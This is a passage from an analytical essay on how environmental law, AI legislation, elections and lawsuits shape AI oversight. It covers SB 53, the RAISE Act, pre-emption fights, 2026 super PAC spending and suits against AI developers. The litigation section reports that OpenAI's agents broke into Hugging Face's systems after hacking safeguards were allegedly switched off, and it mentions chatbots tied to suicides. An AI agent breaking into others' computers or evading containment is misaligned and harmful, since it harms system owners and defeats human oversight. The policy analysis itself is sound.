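Three weeks later Senator Henry Jackson introduced the bill that became the National Environmental Policy Act. The spill can't have been his main reason, because members of Congress had been discussing a national environmental policy since at least the previous year. The first version was mostly a statement of good intentions. At a hearing in April, the political scientist Lynton Caldwell argued that government agencies would ignore the policy unless the law forced them to act. Jackson's committee then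 added a requirement that federal agencies write a detailed statement of the environmental effects before starting any major project. The House passed its version in September by 372 votes to 15. When Nixon signed the Act on 1 January 1970, few lobbyists had noticed how much work the requirement would create.

Earth Day came almost four months later. Senator Gaylord Nelson had visited Santa Barbara in August 1969 and thought students could hold teach-ins about the environment like the ones they were holding about the Vietnam War. His small national office, run by 25-year-old Denis Hayes, left local organisers to plan their own events. About 1,500 colleges and 10,000 schools took part, and so many members of Congress went home to give speeches that Congress did little business that day.

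Congress would probably have passed some kind of clean air law in 1970 anyway. Funding for the existing programme was about to run out, Senator Edmund Muskie had introduced a bill in December 1969, and Nixon had proposed national air standards in February. Public concern had also been growing. In Opinion Research Corporation polls, the share of Americans who said air pollution was a serious problem where they lived rose from 28 per cent in 1965 to 55 per cent in 1968.

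The law became much stricter after Earth Day. Muskie's early proposals were fairly modest, and in May researchers working for the consumer campaigner Ralph Nader published a book accusing him of going easy on polluters. By September his bill required carmakers to cut the main pollutants from new cars by 90 per cent within about five years, although they said they didn't know how. The Senate passed it unanimously. Muskie was then the leading Democratic contender to face Nixon in 1972, and neither man wanted to look weaker than the other on pollution. Earth Day probably helped persuade both men that voters cared, but Nader's attack and their own rivalry also pushed them towards a stricter law.

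The crowds had less to do with the creation of the EPA. An advisory council on government organisation was already studying how to combine the scattered pollution offices before April, and Nixon sent Congress his plan in July.

The organisers of Earth Day then turned to elections. They named twelve members of the House with poor environmental records the "Dirty Dozen", and seven of them lost in 1970, including the chairman of the Public Works Committee. The organisers had picked members in close races, so some would have lost anyway. Congress gave a better sign of lasting support in October 1972, when both houses overrode Nixon's veto of the Clean Water Act. Nixon had objected to its cost, but they overrode him within a day, three weeks before an election. The Act also gave towns $18 billion to build sewage works, so members of Congress would have had a reason to support it whatever they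 thought of pollution.

### What made the laws last

Three features of the Clean Air Act made it hard for later officials to ignore. The first was its deadlines. The EPA had 30 days to propose national limits on the main pollutants, the states then had nine months to write plans to meet them, and the air was supposed to be safe to breathe by about 1975. Many cities missed that date, and carmakers did not fully meet the 90 per cent target until the early 1980s. But they had to ask for each delay in public, and by 1975 most new American cars had catalytic converters.

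The Act also let any citizen sue a polluter for breaking the rules, or sue the EPA for failing to do something the Act required. For example, the EPA accepted in the 1970s that lead in the air was harmful but did not set a limit on it. The Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group, sued, the courts ordered the agency to act, and it set a limit in 1978.

Finally, the EPA gave the laws a permanent staff. In 1981 President Reagan appointed Anne Gorsuch as administrator, and she cut the agency's budget and enforcement. Congress investigated, she resigned in 1983, and the main statutes survived.

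However, studying only the laws that lasted would repeat the mistake of studying only successful campaigns. The Noise Control Act of 1972 also set deadlines, allowed citizen suits and put the EPA in charge. In the early 1980s the Reagan administration closed the EPA's noise office, and hardly anyone objected. The Act is still law but does very little. Because there was no movement against noise, few people wanted to enforce the deadlines or bring citizen suits.

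### California and New York

The first American laws on frontier AI resemble the National Environmental Policy Act in their timing. Small groups of lawmakers and specialists got the AI laws passed before the large marches of 2026 and before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face.

Scott Wiener, a Democratic California state senator from San Francisco, introduced SB 1047 in 2024. Encode, the Center for AI Safety's lobbying arm and Economic Security California sponsored the bill, and wrote and promoted it together. It covered models that cost more than $100 million to train and used more than 10²⁶ operations in training. It would have required developers to write safety plans, pay for outside audits, take reasonable care to prevent catastrophes and be able to shut a model down. Google, Meta, OpenAI and several Democratic members of Congress opposed it.

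To get the bill passed, Wiener dropped a proposed state agency and the criminal penalties for lying to it, and he limited the attorney general's power to sue a company before it had caused harm. Anthropic then said that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. The legislature passed the bill, but Governor Newsom vetoed it, arguing that a rule based on a model's size would miss smaller models that were just as dangerous and would give the public a false sense of security.

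Newsom asked a group of academics for advice, and Wiener based his next bill, SB 53, on their report. This time Anthropic endorsed the bill before it passed, and Newsom signed it in September 2025. The campaigners had given up the audits, the shutdown requirement and the general duty of care in return for a law that requires developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue to publish a safety framework and follow it. Frontier developers must also report serious incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger, and the law protects employees who report dangers. The law doesn't set a minimum level of safety for models, so a company with a weak framework complies as long as it follows that framework.

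New York's RAISE Act had a similar history. Alex Bores, a Democratic member of the state assembly, wrote it with Senator Andrew Gounardes, and the legislature passed it in June 2025. That version would have banned the release of any model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, with fines of up to $30 million for repeat offences. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December only after lawmakers agreed to replace much of the text with language close to California's. The new text dropped the ban and cut the maximum fine to $3 million. It also set a 72-hour reporting deadline, shorter than California's, and created a small office to oversee developers. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027.

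| Law | Main deadline | Who can enforce it | Who runs it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean Air Act (1970) | Safe air by about 1975 | The government or any citizen | A new national agency |
| SB 53 (California) | Incident reports within 15 days | The state attorney general | An existing emergency office |
| RAISE Act (New York) | Incident reports within 72 hours | The state attorney general | A new office in the financial regulator |

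The two AI laws set deadlines for reporting danger, while the Clean Air Act set deadlines for reducing it. Only the attorney general can take a developer to court for breaking either law, so a future attorney general who loses interest could leave it unenforced. Campaigners accepted these terms because the alternative was another veto, and two similar laws in large states at least give Congress a model to copy.

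Other states show how easily a bill can fail or shrink. Doug Fiefia, a Republican in the Utah House who used to work for Google, proposed HB 286, which would have required safety plans and incident reports and protected whistleblowers. A House committee approved it without dissent. In February 2026 the White House wrote to the leader of the state Senate calling it "an unfixable bill", and the bill died in the Senate, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). In June Fiefia challenged a sitting Republican senator in a primary and won with 69.5 per cent of the vote. Defying the White House on AI evidently did not stop him from winning, though the result doesn't prove that Utah Republicans wanted his AI bill.

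Colorado passed a broad law in 2024 against discrimination by AI systems used in decisions such as hiring. Elon Musk's company xAI and the US Justice Department both sued to stop it. Before any court ruled, Colorado replaced the law in May 2026 with a weaker version based on notifying people. Connecticut passed a broad AI law that spring even though industry had asked for a veto.

### Can Congress overrule the states?

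Companies that dislike state AI laws have asked Congress for pre-emption, a federal law that overrides them. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that included a ten-year ban on enforcing most of these laws. Forty state attorneys general, 17 Republican governors, unions, musicians and child-safety groups objected. Senator Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee, whose state protects singers from AI copies of their voices, tried to negotiate a five-year version, then gave up on it. On 1 July the Senate removed the ban by 99 votes to 1.

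That margin makes the Senate look more united than it was. Once the ban was certain to lose, even Ted Cruz, who had led the effort to pass it, voted to remove it. *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws* (Quinlan, 2025) reported that by November Republicans were looking for a way to revive it. That also failed, and in December President Trump signed an executive order instead. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026), the order set up a Justice Department task force whose only job is to challenge state AI laws. It also barred states with "onerous" laws from some federal broadband money. The privacy group EPIC argues that a president has no authority to cancel state laws. By late November 2026, the task force had not won a court ruling against a state AI law.

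In June 2026, House members Obernolte, a Republican, and Trahan, a Democrat, put forward a draft bill that combined federal rules with limits on state laws (*Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*, Obernolte and Trahan, 2026). The limits would have lasted three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026), and a safety group said the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. More than 200 state lawmakers from 42 states signed a letter opposing the limits. One of them, Fiefia, later said that three years is "a lifetime in AI" (*Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*, Keith, 2026).

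The two representatives came back in July with a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act. It would cover only developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ operations and would stop states from adding their own rules on risk disclosure, outside audits and incident reports. Risk disclosure and incident reports are the main subjects of the California and New York laws.

On 19 November, after Democrats had won the House, Trahan proposed turning this limit into a floor, which would override only state laws weaker than the federal one. For example, if the federal law required incident reports within seven days, it would override California's 15-day rule but not New York's 72-hour rule. The July version could override both. Lau and colleagues report that Trahan also wants disclosure and audits when companies use AI to build better AI, and that Obernolte has not agreed to the changes.

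The industry argues for one national rule because fifty different laws are expensive to follow, especially for small firms. Its trade association, the CCIA, counted 1,134 state AI bills in 2025, of which 131 became law. It also claims that pre-emption would save the federal government about $600 billion by 2035. But Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) notes that about $561 billion of this is extra tax revenue that the association, using its own assumptions, expects from faster use of AI. The point about small firms is reasonable for laws on chatbots or age checks, but it has little to do with the FRONTIER Act, because a company that can afford to train a model with 10²⁶ operations can also pay for lawyers in two states.

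### The bill to ban superintelligence

Bernie Sanders and Greg Casar, a Democratic representative from Texas, introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on 23 September 2026. It would permanently ban superintelligence and pause other advanced AI until a new federal department had set rules and begun reviewing models. In the House version, the pause would apply to AI trained with more than 10²⁵ operations.

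The bill defines superintelligence in two ways and bans any system that meets either definition. One covers any system that could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity, including by overthrowing the US government. The other depends on how a system compares with humans, and the sponsors have described it inconsistently. The summary by Sanders and Casar covers systems that "match or exceed" human abilities across a broad range of tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. Their statement at the bill's introduction, reprinted in Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, describes AI that exceeds human abilities across most domains. A system as good as a competent lawyer, programmer and accountant might be illegal under the summary's wording but legal under the statement's.

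People who recklessly break the law could go to prison for up to 20 years, and companies could forfeit the assets involved, according to Tom's Guide. MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI* (2026) explains that under what the sponsors call the "corporate death penalty," a court could also permanently dissolve a company. The new department could order a dangerous system taken offline and would supervise the destruction of any superintelligence.

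The bill's pause would give companies above the threshold a reason to want the department running quickly, because they would remain paused until it was. Under the Clean Air Act, by contrast, polluters gained time whenever the EPA was late. But the companies would also have a reason to want easy approvals, and the president would choose the department's head. A president who opposed the law could appoint someone to write weak rules within a few months.

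Landes (2026), in *Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence Ban*, lists other objections. The definition has to hold up in court, and some Democrats may not accept 20-year sentences. An American pause could also let rivals catch up without making anyone safer. The sponsors respond to this last point that the bill directs the government to seek international agreements and use export controls. But the pause would begin at once, and an agreement with China could take years. People who think American companies are close to building something uncontrollable may accept that risk, while those who think the danger is further off have a good reason to want the agreement first.

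The bill has almost no chance of becoming law before 2029. Most bills need 60 of the 100 votes in the Senate, where Democrats and their allies will have 56 from January. Even if all of them supported it, they would need four Republicans. Trump could then veto it, and overriding the veto would take two-thirds of each house. Democrats would be 11 votes short in the Senate and about 30 short in the House.

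Sanders may see the bill mainly as a way to make other measures look moderate. In March he had also introduced a bill to stop the construction of new data centres until Congress passed laws to protect the public from AI. Many voters already dislike data centres, and this bill uses that as leverage for rules that few of them have asked for. A reworked FRONTIER Act has better prospects than either bill. More than two dozen House members from both parties have formed an AI Safety and Innovation Caucus to help write such legislation, but Trump would have to sign it too.

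### What voters decided in November 2026

The clearest votes were on data centres. *Voters favored limiting data center development* (Bonatesta, 2026) counted 41 local measures on 3 November, and the side that wanted limits won 40 of them. Voters approved 27 measures against data centres and rejected 13 that favoured them. The side that wanted limits lost only in Harwood, a North Dakota town of fewer than a thousand people. News reports often gave the election total as 46 out of 47, but that figure covers the whole year and includes six earlier votes. Other trackers counted 43 or 44 local restrictions, probably because they defined restrictions differently.

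Nine of these 40 votes were on non-binding statements. Five of the measures that passed were complete bans, 12 were partial bans, and three were six-month moratoriums in Maine. Many of the limits apply only to large sites, typically those that use more than 25 megawatts, and state law often protects projects that already have approval. The National Law Review's *Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026) adds that existing data centres may be able to charge more rent because they will face less competition. The votes could therefore benefit some of the companies that residents were angry with.

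One measure in Kansas imposes a ten-year ban on data centres that use more than 100,000 gallons of water a day, and only another public vote can reverse it, according to The New Republic's *10 States With Data Centers on the Ballot All Voted to Ban* (2026). The council therefore can't quietly drop the ban once the campaign is over.

Residents did much of the work themselves. More than half of the measures began as citizens' initiatives, according to Mother Jones' *Midterm rout for data centers* (2026). The group Data Center Resistance claims that the industry and its allies outspent local campaigns by about 100 to 1. This claim comes from one side of the fight, but the spending failed even if the true ratio was much lower. An organiser in northern Florida said that when he knocked on doors, people kept bringing up utility bills and data centres before he did.

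AI was still not the main issue for most American voters. In the AP Voter Poll, about four in ten voters named the economy as the most important issue facing the country and about three in ten named the state of democracy, leaving about three in ten for all other issues combined, according to PBS News' *AP Voter Poll* (2026). Exit polls for NBC and CBS found that more than half of voters called AI or data centres a major factor in their choice. These results are compatible because voters could call several issues major factors but name only one as the most important. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) also says that data centres were not the most crucial issue, and that most Republicans who opposed them voted for Republicans anyway.

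Some candidates still thought the subject was worth advertising. In Ohio, Sherrod Brown called his Republican opponent "the face of data centers" and beat him by about five points. Democrats won large majorities in Congress and six more governorships, but AI explains little of that success. The president's party usually loses seats in midterm elections, and The Straits Times' *US midterms* reports that voters were angry about the cost of living and the war in Iran.

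### What the super PACs bought

Two networks of super PACs fought over AI policy in 2026. Leading the Future, which wants light federal rules, spent at least $54 million. Public First, which wants stricter ones, spent more than $63 million by its own figures, according to NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*. The safety side was therefore at least as well funded, though both networks spent far less than Elon Musk, who gave more than $445 million, mostly to help Republicans. Much of Public First's support also comes from the AI industry, including Anthropic and its chief executive, Dario Amodei. Anthropic may gain from rules that its rivals find harder to follow.

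Leading the Future backed 48 candidates for Congress and 41 won, with two races still undecided when NDTV Profit reported. Public First backed 17, and ten won. But many of Leading the Future's candidates were in safe seats and would have won without its help. According to HR NEWS (2026), The Intercept found that by late October only 5 per cent of the two networks' direct spending had gone to contested races in the general election. The networks had spent $50.7 million on the primaries and then largely stopped.

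*Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways* (White, 2026) covers only competitive races, which makes it a fairer test. AI and cryptocurrency super PACs backed the losing side in nine of the first twelve races decided, and spent $74.7 million on those nine. Most of that spending was probably not about AI, since the cryptocurrency industry spent $64 million trying to defeat Brown in Ohio.

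The most expensive fight over AI was a Democratic primary in Manhattan in June. Leading the Future spent about $8 million against Alex Bores because he had written the RAISE Act. Public First spent between $13 million and $15 million supporting him, depending on the count. He lost by about four points to Micah Lasher, who had the support of the governor and the retiring congressman, and $10 million from a group backed by Michael Bloomberg. It is hard to say whether the attacks caused Bores's defeat. Some observers thought they had helped him by giving him an enemy to run against.

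Leading the Future did lose some donors over the attacks. OpenAI employees objected so strongly that the company's president, Greg Brockman, withdrew a planned second gift of $25 million, and the investor Ron Conway said he would not give again. In the autumn the network and a related group spent more than $4 million on Darline Graham, a Republican senator in South Carolina, who lost in a state Trump had won by 18 points.

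Bores's allies elsewhere did better. Scott Wiener won a seat in Congress, and so did Manny Rutinel, who had worked on Colorado's AI law, so two of the three best-known authors of state AI laws will be in the House in January. Public First was less successful with Republicans, several of whom lost, according to UA.News' *Two AI-linked committees spent $4.8 million backing Graham, who lost*.

Winning candidates do not always do what their donors want. Leading the Future spent more than $2 million on advertisements for Byron Donalds, the incoming governor of Florida, who then supported state AI rules that the group's funders oppose. Ben McAdams of Utah, one of the main Democrats the group has backed, also wants federal limits on AI.

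Leading the Future can still get much of what it wants from the new Congress, because stopping a bill is easier than passing one. Its spokesman pointed out after the election that AI regulation needs 60 votes in the Senate. Forty-one senators can block it, and the new Senate will have 44 Republicans.

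## Using courts and liability

People can sue AI companies even if senators block a bill to regulate AI. Judges must rule on the cases before them, including those on subjects legislators would rather avoid. Campaigners have used lawsuits to end a county's pesticide spraying, to hold a regulator to a timetable and to make the Dutch government cut emissions. By late 2026, American states and campaign groups were asking judges to restrict or halt the development of new AI models.

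### Standing, causation and remedy

A judge can issue an injunction, an order to stop an act, or can order an agency to make a decision it has delayed. Before a trial, each side can usually demand documents from the other, and some of these later become public. Damages make harmful conduct more expensive for the defendant and for other companies that might face similar claims.

A ruling can also define a duty whose existence was uncertain. In November 2026 OpenAI was defending suits in California over one of the deadliest mass shootings in Canadian history. It argued that the court should not hold it to the same standard as psychotherapists, who have to warn the authorities about a patient's credible threats of violence (Field, 2026, *OpenAI Says It's Not A Therapist In Canadian Shooting Suits*).

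Cases about risk often fail on one of three requirements. The first is standing, the right to bring the case. In American federal courts, plaintiffs generally have to show that the defendant has harmed them in particular, or is about to. Someone who sues only because they fear that AI will kill everyone would probably not meet this requirement, since everyone else faces the same risk.

Plaintiffs must also prove that the defendant's conduct caused the harm. Suppose a chemical leak raises a town's cancer cases from 100 to 150 a year. The leak caused a third of the cases, but each patient can show only a one in three chance that it caused theirs. Courts generally require more than a one in two chance, so all 150 might lose.

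Finally, the court must have the power to order a remedy that would help. Money can help a person with a broken leg but would be no use after human extinction, so a plaintiff who fears extinction has to ask for an order beforehand, when the harm is still a prediction.

### DDT, from a county to the country

In 1957 a group of Long Island residents sued to stop government planes from spraying their land with DDT. They lost, but the evidence they gathered helped Rachel Carson write *Silent Spring*.

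In 1966 Victor Yannacone, a local lawyer, tried again, suing the Suffolk County Mosquito Control Commission on behalf of his wife, Carol. Scientists from the area, including the biologist Charles Wurster, supplied evidence that DDT harmed fish and birds. That August the judge temporarily stopped the county from using DDT. He later decided that the question belonged to the legislature and ended the case, but by then the county had switched to other insecticides, and it did not return to DDT. In October 1967 the campaigners founded the Environmental Defense Fund (EDF) to bring more cases.

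In Wisconsin, opponents of DDT used a state law that let citizens ask for a ruling on whether a substance was a pollutant. The hearing ran from December 1968 to May 1969, and lawyers for the Environmental Defense Fund (EDF) could question the industry's scientists under oath. A year later the examiner ruled that DDT did pollute the state's water.

EDF and other groups also petitioned the federal Department of Agriculture in October 1969. They asked it to cancel DDT's registrations, which would start a long review while sales continued, and to suspend them, which would stop sales at once. The department cancelled four uses and put off deciding on the rest. EDF sued, and in May 1970 a federal appeals court ruled that the group had standing and that judges could review a long enough delay as a refusal. In January 1971 the same court ordered the new EPA, which had taken over pesticide regulation,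 to start cancelling all the remaining uses.

Manufacturers then demanded a hearing, which lasted seven months and included 125 witnesses. The examiner recommended keeping the essential uses of DDT. In June 1972 the EPA's head, William Ruckelshaus, overruled him and banned nearly all uses from the end of that year. The industry challenged the ban in court and lost.

Judges made officials decide whether DDT was too dangerous to sell, rather than deciding it themselves, and the pesticide law already required officials to remove harmful products. The ban was also easier to impose than it would have been a decade earlier, because American use had fallen from about 80 million pounds in 1959 to about 12 million by the early 1970s, partly because insects had become resistant and farmers had other chemicals. American companies could still make DDT for export.

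### A deadline for the ozone layer

The Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC) used a similar method on chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), chemicals that destroy ozone. The EPA had banned most CFC spray cans in 1978. In 1980 it announced that it was considering limits on other uses, such as refrigeration, but then dropped the idea.

The Clean Air Act required the EPA to act if its head judged that a substance "may reasonably be anticipated" to damage the ozone layer and so endanger health. NRDC sued in 1984, arguing that the EPA's 1980 announcement amounted to that judgement and that the agency therefore had to regulate. The Act's wording made causation much easier to show, because NRDC didn't have to prove that chemicals from refrigerators had caused a particular patient's skin cancer.

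The two sides settled, and the EPA agreed to propose a decision by May 1987 and make it final by that November, though it later got more time. American manufacturers now faced a possible rule that would bind them but not their foreign competitors. In September 1986 their main lobby group said it would accept international limits, and a year later governments agreed on the Montreal Protocol. The suit wasn't the main reason for these changes, because scientists had reported the ozone hole in 1985 and DuPont was working on substitutes. Its most likely effect was on the timing, since the deadline made waiting less attractive to companies.

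AI campaigners can't copy either case yet, because no American law requires a federal agency to act on dangerous AI models, and citizens can't enforce the California and New York AI laws. Campaigners would first need a law like the Clean Air Act.

### Urgenda and the climate cases

Urgenda, a Dutch environmental foundation, had no such law on climate change to rely on when it sued the Netherlands in 2013 with 886 citizens, asking for deeper cuts in greenhouse gas emissions. It had little trouble establishing standing because Dutch law lets foundations sue in the general interest.

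On causation, the government pointed out that the country produced only about 0.5 per cent of the world's emissions. The courts answered that every country is responsible for its own share, since otherwise each could use the same excuse. Climate scientists had found that rich countries needed to cut emissions by 25 to 40 per cent from 1990 levels by 2020, and the government had accepted that range in international talks. Its policies were on course for 17 per cent at most. In June 2015 a court in The Hague ordered a cut of at least 25 per cent and let the government choose how to achieve it.

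The first ruling relied on a general duty of care in Dutch civil law. An appeals court upheld the order in 2018, citing the rights to life and to private and family life, and the Supreme Court agreed in December 2019. The government closed a coal plant early, limited others and announced about €3 billion of measures. Emissions in 2020 were just over 25 per cent below the 1990 level, partly because of the pandemic and a mild winter, but they rose again in 2021.

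Similar cases elsewhere have had mixed results. In *Juliana v. United States*, 21 young Americans asked the courts to order a plan to phase out fossil fuels. A federal appeals court accepted in 2020 that climate change was harming some of them, but ruled by two votes to one that judges had no power to order and supervise such a plan. In 2021 a Dutch court told Shell to cut its emissions by 45 per cent by 2030. An appeals court cancelled the order in 2024. It accepted that Shell had a duty to reduce emissions but found no agreed percentage that applied to a single company.

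In July 2025 the International Court of Justice, the United Nations' main court, gave a unanimous advisory opinion on climate change. Law students from Pacific islands had started the campaign for it in 2019, and Vanuatu took their idea to the General Assembly. The judges concluded that governments must take care to prevent significant harm to the climate, including by regulating companies. A government that fails may have to stop what it is doing, and may have to pay compensation if an injured country can show a sufficiently direct link to its losses. The opinion is not binding, but lawyers can cite it in cases that lead to binding rulings.

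The principle that a government must regulate companies to prevent grave harm could plausibly apply to AI, but the evidence would be much harder to supply. Urgenda could rely on a figure the Dutch government had already accepted, while AI experts don't agree on how large the risk is or what limit would be safe.

### Chatbots and addictive apps

The AI suits that have progressed furthest concern people who have already died or suffered harm. In October 2024 Megan Garcia sued Character Technologies, its founders and Google after her 14-year-old son, who had spent months talking to one of the company's chatbots, killed himself. She claimed that the product was defective and that its makers were negligent and failed to warn users. The company argued that the First Amendment protected its chatbot's output. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida said she was not prepared to treat the chatbot's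 words as speech at that stage and let most of the claims proceed. Character Technologies and Google agreed to settle in January 2026, so no jury decided whether the chatbot had caused the death.

Adam Raine's parents brought similar claims against OpenAI in San Francisco in August 2025. OpenAI denied causing his death and argued that he had misused ChatGPT. In October 2026, Geo.tv's *OpenAI faces yet another legal challenge* reported that the company faced dozens of private suits over suicides, mental health crises and violence, but mentioned no verdicts.

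The companies changed their products anyway. OpenAI added parental controls within weeks of the Raine suit, and Character Technologies stopped under-18s from having open-ended chats in November 2025. Bad publicity and the threat of new laws were also pushing them to make such changes.

In March 2026 a Los Angeles jury ruled on the closely related question of addictive design. It found Meta and YouTube negligent and awarded $6 million to a 20-year-old woman who had used their apps since childhood, with Meta responsible for 70 per cent. CBS News' *Meta and YouTube found liable on all charges* explains that her lawyers got around Section 230, the law that protects internet companies from liability for what users post, by challenging the apps' design rather than their content. The trial judge refused to overturn the verdict in June, according to MediaPost's *Judge Rejects Meta And Google Bid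 To Overturn 'Addiction' Verdict* (2026), and the companies appealed in July.

Six million dollars is a small sum for Meta, but this was a test case for thousands of other lawsuits. If 2,000 plaintiffs won the same amount, the total would be $12 billion. New Mexico won a separate trial against Meta, and the judge imposed limits on the company's AI chatbots as well as penalties of $942 million.

In August, during another trial, Meta agreed to settle with almost every state for up to $18 billion. According to Outlook India's *Meta Agrees To Landmark $18 Billion Settlement With US States*, Meta would pay $12.7 billion over ten years and the other $5.3 billion only if TikTok and YouTube made comparable deals. The guaranteed part is about $1.3 billion a year, well under 1 per cent of Meta's annual revenue of about $200 billion. Florida's attorney general called it "peanuts" and did not join the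 settlement.

The other terms may matter more. Meta must set default time limits for teenagers and give an independent auditor broad access to its information and the right to speak to the attorneys general. It must also stop making misleading statements about safety. One executive had publicly promoted a "Take a Break" feature, and at trial the states confronted the executive with an internal document showing that 1.8 per cent of teenagers used it. National Law Review's *Meta Settles Multistate Child Safety and Privacy Litigation* notes that the states will be able to enforce the ban on misleading statements directly, without proving a new breach of consumer law. A judge still had to approve the deal.

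A settlement like Meta's could make one AI developer accept the outside audits that campaigners failed to win through SB 1047.

### Suits over AI agents

The intrusions by OpenAI's agents in the summer of 2026 led to a different kind of case, in which plaintiffs ask a court to prevent future harm.

| Filed in 2026 | Plaintiff | Defendant | Main order sought | Latest reported stage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
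| 1 June, with a new request on 28 September | Florida | OpenAI and Sam Altman | No new models without outside oversight | Request pending in mid-November |
| 29 September | Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST) | OpenAI | No unauthorised access to other people's computers | OpenAI disputes the claim; no ruling reported |
| 14 October | Eight states, each in its own court | OpenAI | Changes to ChatGPT, and no self-improving models unless OpenAI can ensure they share human values | No ruling reported |
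| 12 November | Four non-profits | OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division | No further development or release of new models | No ruling reported |

LASST, a legal non-profit, has difficulty with standing because the agents broke into Hugging Face, not LASST. Hugging Face's chief executive said his company lacked the time and resources for a legal fight, according to Playtech.ro's *OpenAI este dată în judecată după atacul asupra Hugging Face*, and he asked OpenAI for $100 million worth of computing instead. California's hacking law gives the right to sue to the computer's owner, so LASST is using the state's Unfair Competition Law, which covers businesses that break other laws. LASST says it was harmed by having to divert resources to educating regulators and the public about the incident, as The Pulse of NH's *OpenAI sued by safety group over autonomous hack of Hugging Face*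 reports.

Suing in state court helps LASST here. In 2023 California's Supreme Court ruled that an organisation can sue under this law if it spent staff time responding to a threat to its mission, as long as it didn't do so just to prepare the lawsuit. A year later the US Supreme Court ruled that a group can't establish standing in federal court just by spending its own resources.

LASST must also show that OpenAI "knowingly" gained access to Hugging Face's systems. A California law in force since January 2026 stops AI developers from escaping liability by arguing that the AI acted on its own. The law removes one defence but doesn't prove that anyone at OpenAI knew what the agents were doing. LASST argues that employees either knew or were wilfully blind, partly because OpenAI had switched off safeguards against hacking and given the agents tasks they couldn't solve as intended (Lotz (2026),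 in *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack*). OpenAI called the suit "completely without merit".

The four non-profits make a similar claim about diverted resources but ask for far more. According to Boston 25 News' *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*, they want five companies to stop developing models altogether. They quote the companies' leaders, including Anthropic's Dario Amodei, who put the chance of AI going very badly at one in four. The quotes help show that the companies could foresee the danger, but not that any particular model will cause it. The order they want is the weakest part of their case. A judge who granted it would have to decide when the five companies could safely resume, and the *Juliana* court refused to attempt that sort of supervision. LASST's request is easier to grant, but an order not to break into computers mostly repeats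 what the law already requires.

State governments are in a stronger position because consumer protection laws let attorneys general sue on behalf of the public without showing that the state itself was harmed. The eight states accuse OpenAI of misleading people about ChatGPT's safety and of creating a public nuisance. Fortune's *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'* (2026) reports that Idaho's complaint even refers to "a plausible threat of civilizational collapse". But most of the reported claims are about children and vulnerable users, so a settlement could address those without covering self-improving models.

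Florida's request for outside oversight cites the Hugging Face incident and another involving an Australian government health system, according to La Nación's *La nueva batalla judicial de Florida con la IA*. OpenAI responded that it had already paused training of its most capable models and would not resume without more safeguards (Hindustan Times' *Nonprofit groups sue OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and SpaceX's AI division*). A court order might therefore change little at first, but OpenAI would need a judge's permission to end a court-imposed pause, while it can end its own whenever it likes.

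### Can liability deter a catastrophe?

Damages above what a company owns add no deterrence, because the company can't pay them. Economists call this the judgment-proof problem. Suppose an AI accident killed 100 million people and a court valued each life at $10 million. The damages would total $1,000 trillion, and a company worth $1 trillion would go bankrupt after paying a thousandth of that.

This also distorts the company's decisions before any accident. A safeguard that costs $10 billion and lowers the chance of that accident by one in 10,000 would save the public $100 billion on average, ten times its cost. But the company has only $1 trillion to lose, so the safeguard would save the company just $100 million on average, and installing it would lose the company money.

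The law professor Gabriel Weil has proposed making companies pay for an AI catastrophe in advance, through punitive damages for smaller accidents that could have been much worse. If a certain kind of failure caused one $10 trillion disaster for every thousand survivable accidents, courts would add $10 billion to the damages for each survivable accident. A large company could pay that, and would have good reason to prevent the next one. But nobody knows the actual ratio of survivable accidents to disasters. The US Supreme Court has also said that punitive damages should rarely reach ten times the actual harm, so an accident that did $100 million of damage would usually support less than $1 billion. The first serious accident might also be the catastrophe itself, leaving no earlier case in which to award damages.

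In an ordinary negligence case, the victim has to prove that the company failed to take reasonable care, which is hard when few people outside the company understand how it trains its models. Under strict liability, the company pays for the harm its product or activity causes, however careful it was, so it has a reason to look for precautions that no court would have thought to require. From 9 December 2026, EU countries must apply their strict liability rules for defective products to software, including AI. Victims must still prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused their injury, and they may not be paid in full if the company is bankrupt.

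Compulsory insurance would set aside some money for victims. American nuclear operators must buy $500 million of cover for each site and share the cost of larger accidents up to about $16 billion. In return, the law caps their liability, so the scheme covers victims of a moderate accident, but Congress would decide on any further compensation after the worst one. If an AI developer had $10 billion of cover and a one in 1,000 chance of a full claim each year, its insurer would pay out about $10 million a year on average. A premium near that level would hardly affect a company that spends billions on computing power.

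The insurer's conditions could affect the developer more. An insurer that might lose $10 billion has reason to inspect a developer's safeguards and refuse cover if they are poor, and a developer that couldn't legally train models without cover would have to improve them. But the insurer has almost no past claims from which to estimate the risk. Like the developer, it also has no financial reason to care whether an accident costs $20 billion or ends civilisation, because its own losses stop at $10 billion.

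Liability for past injuries can still lower the larger risk where the same safeguard prevents both. A company that had to pay every time its agents broke into someone's computer would have a reason to contain them better, and better containment might also help with a more dangerous system. The chatbot cases are less useful here because an age check may protect a 14-year-old from a harmful conversation but wouldn't contain an agent that has escaped from a test.

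## Moving from scientists' self-restraint to public oversight

Courts usually act after someone has been harmed. Researchers can stop their work sooner, while the danger is still uncertain, and in 1974 a group of American biologists persuaded their field to do this. Within three years, federal officials had written rules to replace the voluntary halt, and a city council had passed stricter rules into law. In 2026, AI companies paused some of their own work and promised to let outside inspectors in. By the end of November, the heads of two of these companies were asking for limits on the whole industry.

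### A halt without a law

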